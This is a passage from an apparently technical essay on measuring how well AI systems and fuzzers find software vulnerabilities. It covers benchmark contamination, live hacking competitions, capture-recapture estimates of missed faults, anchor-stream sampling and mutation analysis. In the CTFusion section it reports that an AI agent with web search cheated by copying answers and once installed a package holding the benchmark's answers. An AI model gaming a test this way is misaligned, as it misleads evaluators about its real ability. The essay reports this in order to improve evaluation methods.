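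Duong and colleagues acknowledge that the results may still favour the fuzzers from those earlier works. The two best of the nine fuzzers they tested, Hoedur and MultiFuzz, come from works that supplied programs. Fuzzware and SPLITS do too but did much worse, so supplying programs was not enough to do well. Duong and colleagues attribute the success of Hoedur and MultiFuzz to handling input from different parts of a device separately. Some bugs have labels that indicate who reported them (MF for MultiFuzz, for example), so an evaluator could test this explanation by rescoring each fuzzer without the bugs that only it had found.

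Liu, Metzman and colleagues (2023), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2023*, used a different rule for a fuzzing competition. They counted bugs found by any fuzzer in the competition, to avoid favouring bugs that people already knew how to find. This changed little in practice, because each of the 15 programs in the bug-finding part contained one known bug from Google's OSS-Fuzz service, and extensive earlier testing had made a second bug unlikely. The organisers even included two fuzzers, honggfuzz and libFuzzer, because they had helped to find those bugs.

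However, the original finders did not win. In a typical 23-hour trial, libFuzzer found 6 of the 15 bugs, while the best two entrants, AFLRustRust and PASTIS, found 8 each. PASTIS may still have benefited from resembling honggfuzz, an original finder. The two took about the same time to find the various bugs, which suggests that they search in similar ways.

#### The skew of human finders

Using only cases that people found replaces the system's skew with theirs, as the maintainers' fixes in *PROBE* showed.

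A maintainer can at least report scores separately for each kind of finder. If a system finds 30% of the faults that people reported and 33% of those a fuzzer reported, the choice of finder makes little difference. If the figures are 30% and 5%, a combined score depends mostly on how many faults the maintainer happened to collect from each kind of finder.

### Separation by source document

When a system consults a database, the maintainer can remove everything that came from the document reporting the test case, as in the rare-disease experiment. This can remove too much if other documents support the same facts, and too little if other databases have copied them.

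The maintainer should also avoid splitting the cases from one document between training and test, because they may share a cause.

A document is hard to remove from a language model already trained on it, so a test set's maintainer can only check whether the document reveals the answer and whether the model remembers it. Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) made both checks in *VEX-BENCH*. Each of their 75 cases pairs an open-source project with a known vulnerability in outside code that the project uses. A model must decide whether the vulnerability affects the project and, if not, why.

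The cases came from developers' public requests to change their projects. Shi and colleagues read the requests for all 75 cases. Only three discussed whether an attacker could exploit the vulnerability, and none gave the answer that the benchmark uses. The researchers also had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 try to complete the text of 19 requests from memory. The only exact match in 38 attempts was a passage that repeated the request's title, which was in the prompt. A model could still remember the gist of a request, but that would be of limited use because the requests don't contain the answers. Shi and colleagues also deleted each project's version history, which might have contained clues.

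### Separation by date

A model can't have learned an answer in training if the answer was first published after the model's training data ended. AI Beat (2026) describes N-Day-Bench, a benchmark from Winfunc Research. Every month, it scans 1,000 entries in GitHub's security advisory database and selects suitable vulnerabilities that became public after the models' training data ended. In April 2026, it selected 47.

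| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5 |

The 4-point gap between first and second place, which AI Beat calls meaningful, could easily be due to chance. If a model passes or fails each case, a score of 80% on 47 cases has a standard error of about 6 points. Twelve months at this rate would provide 564 cases and reduce the error to less than 2 points, but by then newer models might have trained on the earliest cases. Recent sets are small for this reason. *ZeroDayBench* has 22 new vulnerabilities, so a score of 50% has a standard error of about 11 points.

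The filtering rejects about 95% of the advisories, which may also skew the mix of test cases. In April the benchmark did not yet include code without flaws, so it couldn't measure how often a model raises false alarms.

Choosing test cases by date does not exclude a system's own discoveries and may even favor them, because everything a model finds after its release is newer than its training data. If users report the vulnerabilities it finds and these enter GitHub's database, a later edition of the benchmark may test the model on them. To prevent this, the maintainer would have to check who found each vulnerability.

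New cases can also have wrong answers. The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) examined EVMBench, a benchmark of faults in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. OpenZeppelin focused on audits published after the models' training data ended in August 2025, because the models were least likely to have memorised those. It found at least four vulnerabilities that were listed as severe but were not valid.

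### Separation by secrecy

The 2023 fuzzing competition let entrants develop their fuzzers on 29 public programs and kept 24 others secret until the final, including 10 of the 15 programs with known bugs. Keeping programs secret is usually difficult because developers need to see a program to make their tools work with it. The competition's software avoided this problem by running every fuzzer on every program through the same interface. But the final ranking used both the public and secret programs, so entrants could have tuned their fuzzers to 5 of the 15 bugs.

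Developers can still adapt a system to hidden cases by submitting it repeatedly and seeing its scores. A maintainer who allows many submissions therefore needs a rule such as *REUSE* to limit what developers can learn from the scores.

#### Live competitions

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tests AI agents in live hacking competitions. The tasks are new and have no published solutions, so the agents can be allowed to search the web. All the agents share one team account. A program between them and the competition shows each agent only its own progress and submits only the first correct answer to each task. This keeps one agent's success from helping the others and prevents the extra agents from distorting the scoreboard.

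Two agents, each running on three models, solved an average of 6.3% of the tasks in five competitions in 2025. The same combinations solved 14.4% of the tasks in NYU CTF Bench, a public collection from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. Lee and colleagues can't determine how much of the gap comes from leaked solutions and how much from differences in difficulty.

They did find direct evidence that public solutions can raise scores. When they gave one of the agents a web search tool, its success rate on the old tasks rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. In 63 of the 71 cheating attempts in the logs, the agent copied the answer from an outside source. In one case, it installed a software package that contained the answers to the whole benchmark. An agent with web access can therefore get a misleading score, but the 14.4% came from agents without web search, so any leakage there must have come mainly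 from training data.

The three models ranked in the same order on the old and new tasks. This is mild evidence that old tasks can be used to compare models, although the rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six.

Live tasks are usable only for a short time, so Lee and colleagues couldn't repeat the runs often enough to calculate reliable margins of error, and a model released next month can't be tested on the same tasks under the same conditions. The tasks are also puzzles that people designed to have a solution, so success on them is an uncertain guide to how many accidental faults an agent would find in ordinary software.

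#### Secrets that outsiders can check

*VEX-Bench* used public projects and vulnerabilities and kept only the answers secret, so an agent could search for background information without finding the solution. But Shi and colleagues planned to release data that include the answers. After such a release, models could train on the answers and agents could look them up.

Never releasing the answers avoids this problem but makes errors harder to find. OpenZeppelin could identify the invalid cases in EVMBench because it had access to them. With a secret set, outsiders have to trust the maintainer or appoint an auditor.

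Carlini and colleagues used a partial solution for vulnerabilities that were too dangerous to publish before developers had fixed them. For each document describing these vulnerabilities, they published a hash, a short code calculated from the document's contents. Nobody can practically work out the document from the hash, but once the document is public, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the document hasn't changed.

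A benchmark maintainer could publish one hash of the entire list of cases and answers before the first test, so that others could later verify that nobody had changed the list. Separate hashes for each case would be less useful, because the maintainer could later reveal only the convenient cases. Even a hash of the full list would not show that the answers are correct. Keeping the list secret also doesn't make the test less circular if the system being tested found the cases itself.

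### Separation by confirming party

Five people with experience in software engineering and security provided the answers in *VEX-Bench*, spending about 30 minutes on each case. They first labelled the same 15 cases independently. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.667, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. After discussing their differences, they divided up further cases, and at least one other person reviewed each label. Reviewers accepted 88.3% of the labels without changes. Agreement on the first 15 cases better indicates how hard the judgments were, because someone who sees an existing label may be inclined to accept it.

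Some of the final answers are still debatable. Shi and colleagues reviewed five cases in which GPT-5.5 said an attack would require a special configuration, while the official answer was that the program never reaches the vulnerable code. In four of them, both explanations were valid. They kept the official answers because their rules gave priority to unreachable code. This disadvantaged GPT-5.5, but changing only the answers that one model disputed would have been discrepant analysis again.

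A conventional tool can also confirm cases without making the same mistakes as a language model, but relying on one may limit the kinds of cases included. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because AddressSanitizer can verify them reliably. A benchmark that required this kind of confirmation would leave out most logic errors.

### A procedure for maintainers

A maintainer of a benchmark of software faults could combine the five methods as follows:

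1. For every case, record provenance: everyone who found it independently, when, and with which tools and model versions. Include who confirmed it, where and when it was published, and which tools the developers had already used on the program.
2. Before the system searches anything, choose some projects at random and set them aside. Set aside whole projects, because faults in the same project may be related. Publish a hash of the list.
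3. Have people and unrelated tools search those projects without seeing one another's results. Others should then confirm the findings without knowing who made them.
4. Test the system on the set-aside projects only when its developers have finished changing it. Remove any reports of the test cases from databases it can consult, and block web access unless the answers are still unpublished.
5. On the rest of the benchmark, report each system's score twice, once on all cases and once without those that only the system found.
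6. Apply the same exclusion to its relatives, treating the whole family as one finder. To compare several systems, leave out the exclusive finds of all their families, so that everyone takes the same test.
7. Keep the system's own finds as a regression test and report the result separately.
8. Replace some of the projects regularly.

In the 1,000-fault example, the two scores in step 5 would be 68% and 30%. The difference between them shows how much the score depends on faults the system found itself. The lower score can still be wrong if the other finders found mostly easy faults or mostly hard ones.

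The last step guards against tools that suit one particular test. *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (Paaßen and Davi, 2026) gives the example of LAVA-M, a test set whose artificial bugs were all of one type. Fuzzers with a technique for that type could find all of them but could not do as well on real bugs. Paaßen and Davi recommend reusing some programs from earlier evaluations, so that results remain comparable, and changing the others.

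The set-aside projects take the most work, because other finders have to search them and people have to check what those finders report. At half an hour per case, as in *VEX-Bench*, labelling 600 cases once would take 300 hours.

### Counting new finds instead

A developer can also abandon the fixed set and count how many previously unknown faults a system finds. Carlini and colleagues turned to this method because Claude Mythos Preview had reached the top of most of their existing benchmarks, and because a model may simply remember the solution to a known fault. If nobody knew about a bug, they argue, it can't have been in the training data, so "a model's discovery of a zero-day must be genuine". (A zero-day is a vulnerability that was previously unknown.)

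The argument is sound about memorisation, because a confirmed new vulnerability proves that the system can find some real faults without already knowing the answer. It doesn't show what share of the faults the system finds, or whether another system would have found more.

*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) turns open-ended discovery into a repeatable test. Each task contains an old version of a program with at least one known fault, which must cause the same crash in three trial runs. The model doesn't have to find that fault, because its score depends on how many distinct crashes it can cause, including those from faults nobody has listed. All models receive the same old version, so repairing the faults one model reports doesn't leave fewer for later models to find.

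Live software lacks that protection. If developers repair the 300 faults that one system found in the 1,000-fault program, an equally good and independent system will find only 210 of the remaining 700. An equally good but related system that would have found 240 of the same 300 faults will find only 60 new ones. Anyone who compared the three counts would wrongly conclude that the first system was the best.

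#### What counts as one fault

Several crashes can come from the same bug. In the firmware for a radio-controlled door lock, one bug caused most of about 1,600 crashes, and Duong and colleagues think that sorting through them led several earlier teams to overlook another bug. In another program, two bugs could crash the software at the same place, so a count based on location would treat them as one. Paaßen and Davi therefore advise against comparing fuzzers by the number of crashes. Grouping similar crashes, as *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* does, reduces the problem but can still overcount or undercount bugs.

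When an AI system reports faults in live software, someone also has to confirm that they are real and serious. Tom's Hardware criticised Anthropic's claim of thousands of severe vulnerabilities for relying on 198 manual reviews. Carlini and colleagues present the larger figures as an extrapolation that holds only if the remaining reports are like the reviewed ones. This assumption is reasonable if the 198 were a random sample, but less so if reviewers started with the most convincing reports.

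#### Equal effort

A count also depends on how long the system searched. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD and several hundred times on FFmpeg, a program for processing video. The run that found the most serious OpenBSD bug cost under $50, but as they point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the relevant cost is the total of under $20,000.

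Dividing the number of faults found by the number of runs doesn't fully correct for effort. Suppose one system finds 30 faults in 1,000 runs and another finds 12 in 100. The second has a higher rate, but its next 900 runs might mostly find the same 12 faults again. A fair comparison needs the same budget for both systems and enough repetitions to average out luck. Paaßen and Davi ran each fuzzer 30 times on each program, for 24 hours each time. According to a review they cite, 55% of the evaluations in 150 fuzzing papers used fewer than ten trials.

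Anthropic also ran a more controlled test, with one run from each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects. The team graded the worst crash in each run from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control of what the program does next).

| Model | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | About 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
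| Claude Mythos Preview | 595 | A handful at levels 3 and 4 combined | | 10 |

The models had the same targets and the same number of runs, so comparing their results gives much better evidence of progress than a total from separate searches. Mythos Preview caused crashes from roughly twice as many entry points. The comparison still has two weaknesses. One model may do more work in a single run than another, and several entry points may lead to the same fault.

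#### The missing denominator

The 7,000 entry points are enough to calculate how often a run succeeds, but not the models' recall, because a run without a crash could mean either that the model missed a fault or that there was none to find.

Paaßen and Davi avoid this problem by measuring something they can count completely. In the programming language Rust, memory errors that attackers can exploit require "unsafe" code, in which programmers have bypassed some of the language's safety checks. They mark all the unsafe code in 20 projects and record which parts each fuzzer reaches. The list doesn't depend on what any earlier finder discovered, and developers gain no advantage from seeing it because the unsafe code is already visible in the source.

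But a tool can reach a piece of code without finding the bug in it. In the 2023 competition, HasteFuzz was among the best at reaching code but found fewer bugs than the leaders. AFL reached less code than its successor AFL++ but found more bugs. To calculate recall, an evaluator would still need to know how many bugs the programs contain, including those that no tool or person has found.

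## Estimating the cases nobody has found

The most direct way to learn how many faults a system missed is to look for them in a random sample of the code where it reported none. In the 1,000-fault example, suppose the system reported nothing in 100,000 of the program's functions (named blocks of code), and no function contains more than one fault. Reviewers draw 2,000 of these functions at random, examine each closely and find 14 faulty. That is 0.7%, which implies about 700 missed faults in the 100,000. The system found 300, so its estimated recall is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%.

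This estimate is quite uncertain because it depends on which functions happened to be sampled. The 95% range for missed faults is about 380 to 1,170, so recall could be from about 20% to 44%. The width of the range depends mainly on how many faulty functions the reviewers find, not on how many functions they examine. To halve the width, they would need to find about 56 faulty functions, which means examining 8,000 functions. At half an hour each, that would take 4,000 hours.

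Rarer faults require even more sampling. Suppose another program of the same size has 100 faults and the system found 30. A sample of 2,000 functions would contain only one or two of the 70 missed faults on average, and about a quarter of the time it would contain none. If none of n sampled items is faulty, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For a sample of 2,000 with no faults, that allows up to about 150 missed faults, so recall could be anything from 17% to 100%.

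The reviewers also have to recognise the faults they are shown. If they notice only 7 of the 14, they will estimate 350 missed faults and a recall of 46%. Another copy of the system would be a cheaper reviewer, but it would probably miss the same faults, so recall would appear close to 100%.

### Estimating from the overlap between finders

Capture-recapture costs much less because it uses faults that people and systems have already found. Biologists developed it to count wild animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, catch a second group later and see what share of it carries a mark. If two finders have a and b finds, with m in common, then:

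estimated total = a × b / m

The system found 300 faults and people found 200, with 60 in common. The system therefore found 30% of the people's faults. If it also found about 30% of all faults, the total is about 300 × 200 / 60, or 1,000. The 30% is the same recall that an evaluator gets by scoring the system against the people's list, and the formula only adds the total. The 95% range for recall is roughly 26% to 37%, narrower than for the random check. But that range accounts only for chance, and it assumes that the system and the people find faults independently.

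Suppose the overlap is 120 instead of 60. The estimated total falls to 500, and the system's recall seems to be 60%. The range around the total also narrows to about 460 to 540, which makes the wrong estimate look more precise than the correct one.

The finders don't have to copy from each other for this to happen. They may simply have the same strengths. In the table, the finders are independent within each kind of fault, but both are better at the easy ones:

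| | Faults | System finds | People find | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy faults | 200 | 180 | 120 | 108 |
| Hard faults | 800 | 120 | 80 | 12 |
| All faults | 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 120 |

Shared blind spots can produce the same numbers. Suppose neither finder can detect 500 of the 1,000 faults, and they search independently for the other 500. The system finds 60% of those and people find 40%, so both find 24%, which is again 120 faults. Capture-recapture then gives an estimate of 500, which is correct for the faults they can detect but omits the 500 they can't.

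An evaluator who sees counts of 300, 200 and 120 can't tell these two programs from one that really has 500 faults. If the evaluator can sort the discovered faults into easy and hard, applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct totals of 200 and 800. Sorting doesn't help with shared blind spots, because the 500 undetectable faults never appear in the results.

The estimate can still serve as a limit. If the evaluator is confident that the finders tend to find the same faults, the program has at least 500 faults and the system's recall is at most 60%. But if people deliberately searched where the system had not, the estimated total is too high. For example, an overlap of 20 faults would give a total of 3,000.

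### Why two models are rarely independent

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports an experiment in which capture-recapture can be checked against a known number of errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted 150 errors in them. A fresh session of the same model found 56 of the errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Independent reviewers would have had about 24 in common. Because the overlap was larger than that, capture-recapture estimates 102 errors instead of 150, and puts GPT-5.4's recall at 63% instead of 43%.

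Sessions of the same model overlapped even more, sharing 52% to 62% of their combined finds, compared with 37% to 46% for sessions of different models. The exact figures are uncertain because a program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and Song didn't check the matches by hand.

Studies of question answering also find that models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, as do models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes become more similar as models improve, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Using better models therefore doesn't make capture-recapture safer, although giving the same wrong answer is not quite the same as overlooking the same fault.

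*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations are weaker evidence of shared blind spots, because a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

People who search for real bugs with AI also tend to find the same ones. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, ask people in their guide *Security bugs* to treat any bug they found with AI as already public. In their experience, such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools, according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*. Anyone who treated two of these researchers as independent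 would greatly underestimate the total number of bugs.

People and conventional tools have shared blind spots too. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) examined ten years of public vulnerability records and found that reports of severe bugs at least a decade old in widely used code became several times more common in 2026. Earlier finders had all missed those bugs, so the overlap between what they found could not have revealed them.

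#### Reading an overlap the right way round

An overlap is also easy to misread. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run in which an AI pipeline confirmed 948 Linux flaws that let a user gain more control of a computer than they should have. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that a third of the flaws were being publicly discussed. If the pipeline had searched independently of everyone else, that would suggest that the others had found about a third of all such flaws. To estimate the pipeline's own recall, an evaluator would instead need the share of publicly discussed flaws of this kind that the pipeline also found.

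Comparing several finders can show that at least some of them break the independence assumption. In *Active-SWE* (2026), coding agents looked for bugs without any report to guide them, and human experts checked what share of each agent's real finds matched bugs already on record. If every agent searched independently of whoever made the record, each share would estimate how complete the record is, so the shares should be similar. They were 48.0% for Claude Opus 4.8, 15.6% for GLM-5.2 and 9.6% for GPT-5.5. For every 100 bugs on record, Claude's share implies about 210 bugs in total and GPT-5.5's implies about 1,040.

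With three or more finders, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* that such models still rest on assumptions the data can't verify.

### Replacing one finder with a random sample

Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance*, argue that only the design of a study can guarantee independence. Their solution is to replace one finder with a random sample of the whole population, which they call an anchor stream. The other finder may search in any way it likes, because chance alone decides what enters the sample. Researchers draw the sample after that search has ended, or at least make sure that neither affects the other. The estimate is:

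estimated total = known cases + new cases in the sample / ψ

Here ψ is the share of the population that the researchers sampled.

*Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) applied this to 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta. Hospital reports had identified 64 patients whose cancer had come back. Specialists then reviewed the medical records of 200 patients chosen at random and found 31 recurrences, 12 among the 64 and 19 new. The sample included 188 of the 965 patients outside the 64, so the estimated total is 64 + 19 × 965/188, or 161.5. The hospital reports therefore had a recall of about 40%, with a 95% range of 31% to 49%.

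| Method | Estimated recurrences | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample alone | 159.5 | 113 to 206 |
| Capture-recapture from the overlap of 12 | 159.0 | 120 to 263 |
| Known cases plus new cases in the sample | 161.5 | 130 to 204 |

The three estimates agree, but the combined method is the most precise because it doesn't have to estimate the 64 known cases. It assumes that those cases are real. An earlier review had confirmed recurrence in 15 patients in the sample, but the specialists judged that three of them had none. If the same share of the 52 known cases outside the sample were wrong, the combined estimate would be about ten too high. Ge and colleagues correct for such errors by multiplying the number of reported cases by the share found to be real in the sample.

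The random check of 2,000 functions uses the same design and gives an estimate of 300 + 14/0.02 = 1,000 faults. The evaluator can make this estimate slightly more precise by adding the people's finds to the known faults, because fewer faults then remain to be estimated. About 3 of the 14 faults in the sample will already be on the people's list, which leaves 11 new ones. The estimate becomes 440 + 11/0.02 = 990, and the system's recall is still 30%. Merging the lists this way doesn't inflate recall, and it doesn't matter how similar the finders are to one another.

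The design requires a list of everything that could be a case, such as the patients in a registry or the functions in a program. Nobody has a list of every prompt that could make a language model fail, but a developer can sample from the requests that users send.

### Weighting cases by their chance of selection

Reviewers can save effort by sampling more heavily where they expect faults, as long as they record each function's chance of selection. If π is that chance, every fault in the sample stands for 1/π faults in the program:

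estimated total = sum of 1/π over all sampled cases

estimated recall = sum of 1/π over the sampled cases that the system found / sum of 1/π over all sampled cases

The formula for the total is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The anchor stream uses a simple version of it that gives known cases a weight of 1 and new ones a weight of 1/ψ.

Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 unflagged functions handle input from outside the program, and that these contain 610 of the 700 missed faults. Reviewers examine 1,000 of these functions and 1,000 of the other 90,000. On average, they find 61 faults in the input-handling functions, each with a weight of 10, and one elsewhere, with a weight of 90. The estimate is therefore 610 + 90, or 700. Without weights, 62 faults in 2,000 functions would imply 3,100 missed faults and a recall of only 9%. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 116 faults,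 compared with 185 for a simple random sample of the same size. However, each fault found in the rest of the code adds 90 to the estimate.

Weights can also correct a skewed benchmark. In the earlier example, the finder found 40% of a program's arithmetic errors and 10% of its input faults, so each arithmetic error in the benchmark should count 2.5 times and each input fault 10 times. The similar system scores 80 × 2.5 + 5 × 10 = 250 out of 1,000, and the opposite system scores 20 × 2.5 + 20 × 10 = 250, so both get the correct 25%. This works only if the builder knows how many faults of each kind the program contains.

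Weighting cannot account for cases that had no chance of being selected. If the reviewers had examined only input-handling functions, even a very large sample would have missed the other 90 faults, and weighting the faults it did contain would not show how many were elsewhere. For the same reason, weighting cannot correct the 100% recall that a search gets on a benchmark made only of cases it found itself.

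### Planted faults

If a tester plants 100 faults in a program and the system finds 30, its recall on those faults is 30%. Whether it would also find 30% of the real faults depends on how closely the planted ones resemble them.

Gopinath and colleagues note that engineers who plant bugs have their own ideas about which bugs can occur and where, and that automatic tools can plant only the types they support, in places they can analyse. The number of planted faults matters too. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), language models searched files containing one to nine vulnerabilities. In C programs, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the vulnerabilities when each file had one, but only 39% when each had nine. Models tended to stop after finding a few. A tester who plants many faults in each file to save time could therefore make a system look much worse than it is.

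Planted faults could also make a system look better than it is. If a tester plants them in a well-known public program, a system that has memorized the original code may detect the changes without being able to identify why they are faults.

A list of planted faults, like any incomplete list, can make precision look too low. In Song's experiment, if a reviewer correctly reported a mistake that Claude had made by accident, the report counted as a false alarm.

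### Mutation analysis of fuzzers

Mutation analysis reduces the tester's influence by making small changes of many kinds throughout a program. For example, it might replace "<" with ">=", add 16 to a limit, or delete a function call. A tool detects a change if it finds an input on which the changed program fails and the original does not.

The method assumes that programmers usually write code that is close to correct, so real faults are small departures from correct code. It also assumes that a test able to detect simple faults will usually detect complex ones too. Gopinath and colleagues cite theory and studies of real software to support both assumptions.

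Görz and colleagues used 31 kinds of change to create 141,278 altered versions of code from seven test programs, and tried four fuzzers on them. Each fuzzer first ran for 48 hours on the original program to collect inputs that reached as much of the code as possible. They tried those inputs on the altered versions, then gave the fuzzer another hour on the versions it had not yet detected. To save time, they tested many changes together when these were unlikely to interfere with one another, but the main experiment still took about 16 years of processor time, or a month on four servers.

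| Fuzzer | Changes detected | Share of all changes |
|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 12,378 | 8.8% |
| Honggfuzz | 12,287 | 8.7% |
| AFL | 11,823 | 8.4% |
| libFuzzer | 10,637 | 7.5% |
| All four combined | 13,053 | 9.2% |

AFL++ ran only 31% of the altered code, and it detected 28% of the changes it reached. It missed the rest of those mainly because fuzzers look for crashes. Görz and colleagues examined 100 changes that the fuzzers had not detected after 24 more hours. They judged that 84 altered the program's behaviour but were unlikely to crash it, 5 might crash it, and 11 did not affect its behaviour. Adding AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors that might not cause a crash, raised the share of all changes that AFL++ detected from 8.8% to only 9.1%.

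These results also show that capture-recapture can badly underestimate the total. All four fuzzers detected the same 78.6% of the changes that any of them detected. The formula, applied to the changes that AFL++ and Honggfuzz detected, would estimate a total of about 12,800 and a recall of 97% for AFL++. The true total is eleven times as high, and the four fuzzers together detected more than 12,800 changes.

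However, the 8.8% doesn't measure AFL++'s recall for real security flaws, because it counts every change equally, while real faults may be concentrated in a few kinds. To see how well the changes represent real flaws, Görz and colleagues examined 100 recent vulnerabilities that developers had repaired. In 71 cases, one of their kinds of change would bring the vulnerability back, though sometimes it would break other parts of the program too. This is good evidence that mutation analysis covers many real vulnerabilities, but it doesn't show that most of the 141,278 changes resemble one. Görz and colleagues therefore recommend the figures mainly for comparing tools. Their ranking of the tools largely matches those from earlier studies.

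Planted faults can also improve the random check of unflagged code. A tester could hide 20 of them among the 2,000 functions that the reviewers examine. If the reviewers find 10 of the 20, they have probably missed about half of the real faults too. The tester would double their estimate of missed faults from 350 to 700, which lowers the system's estimated recall from 46% to the correct 30%. With only 20 planted faults, the correction is rough, since the reviewers' true detection rate could be from about 27% to 73%.
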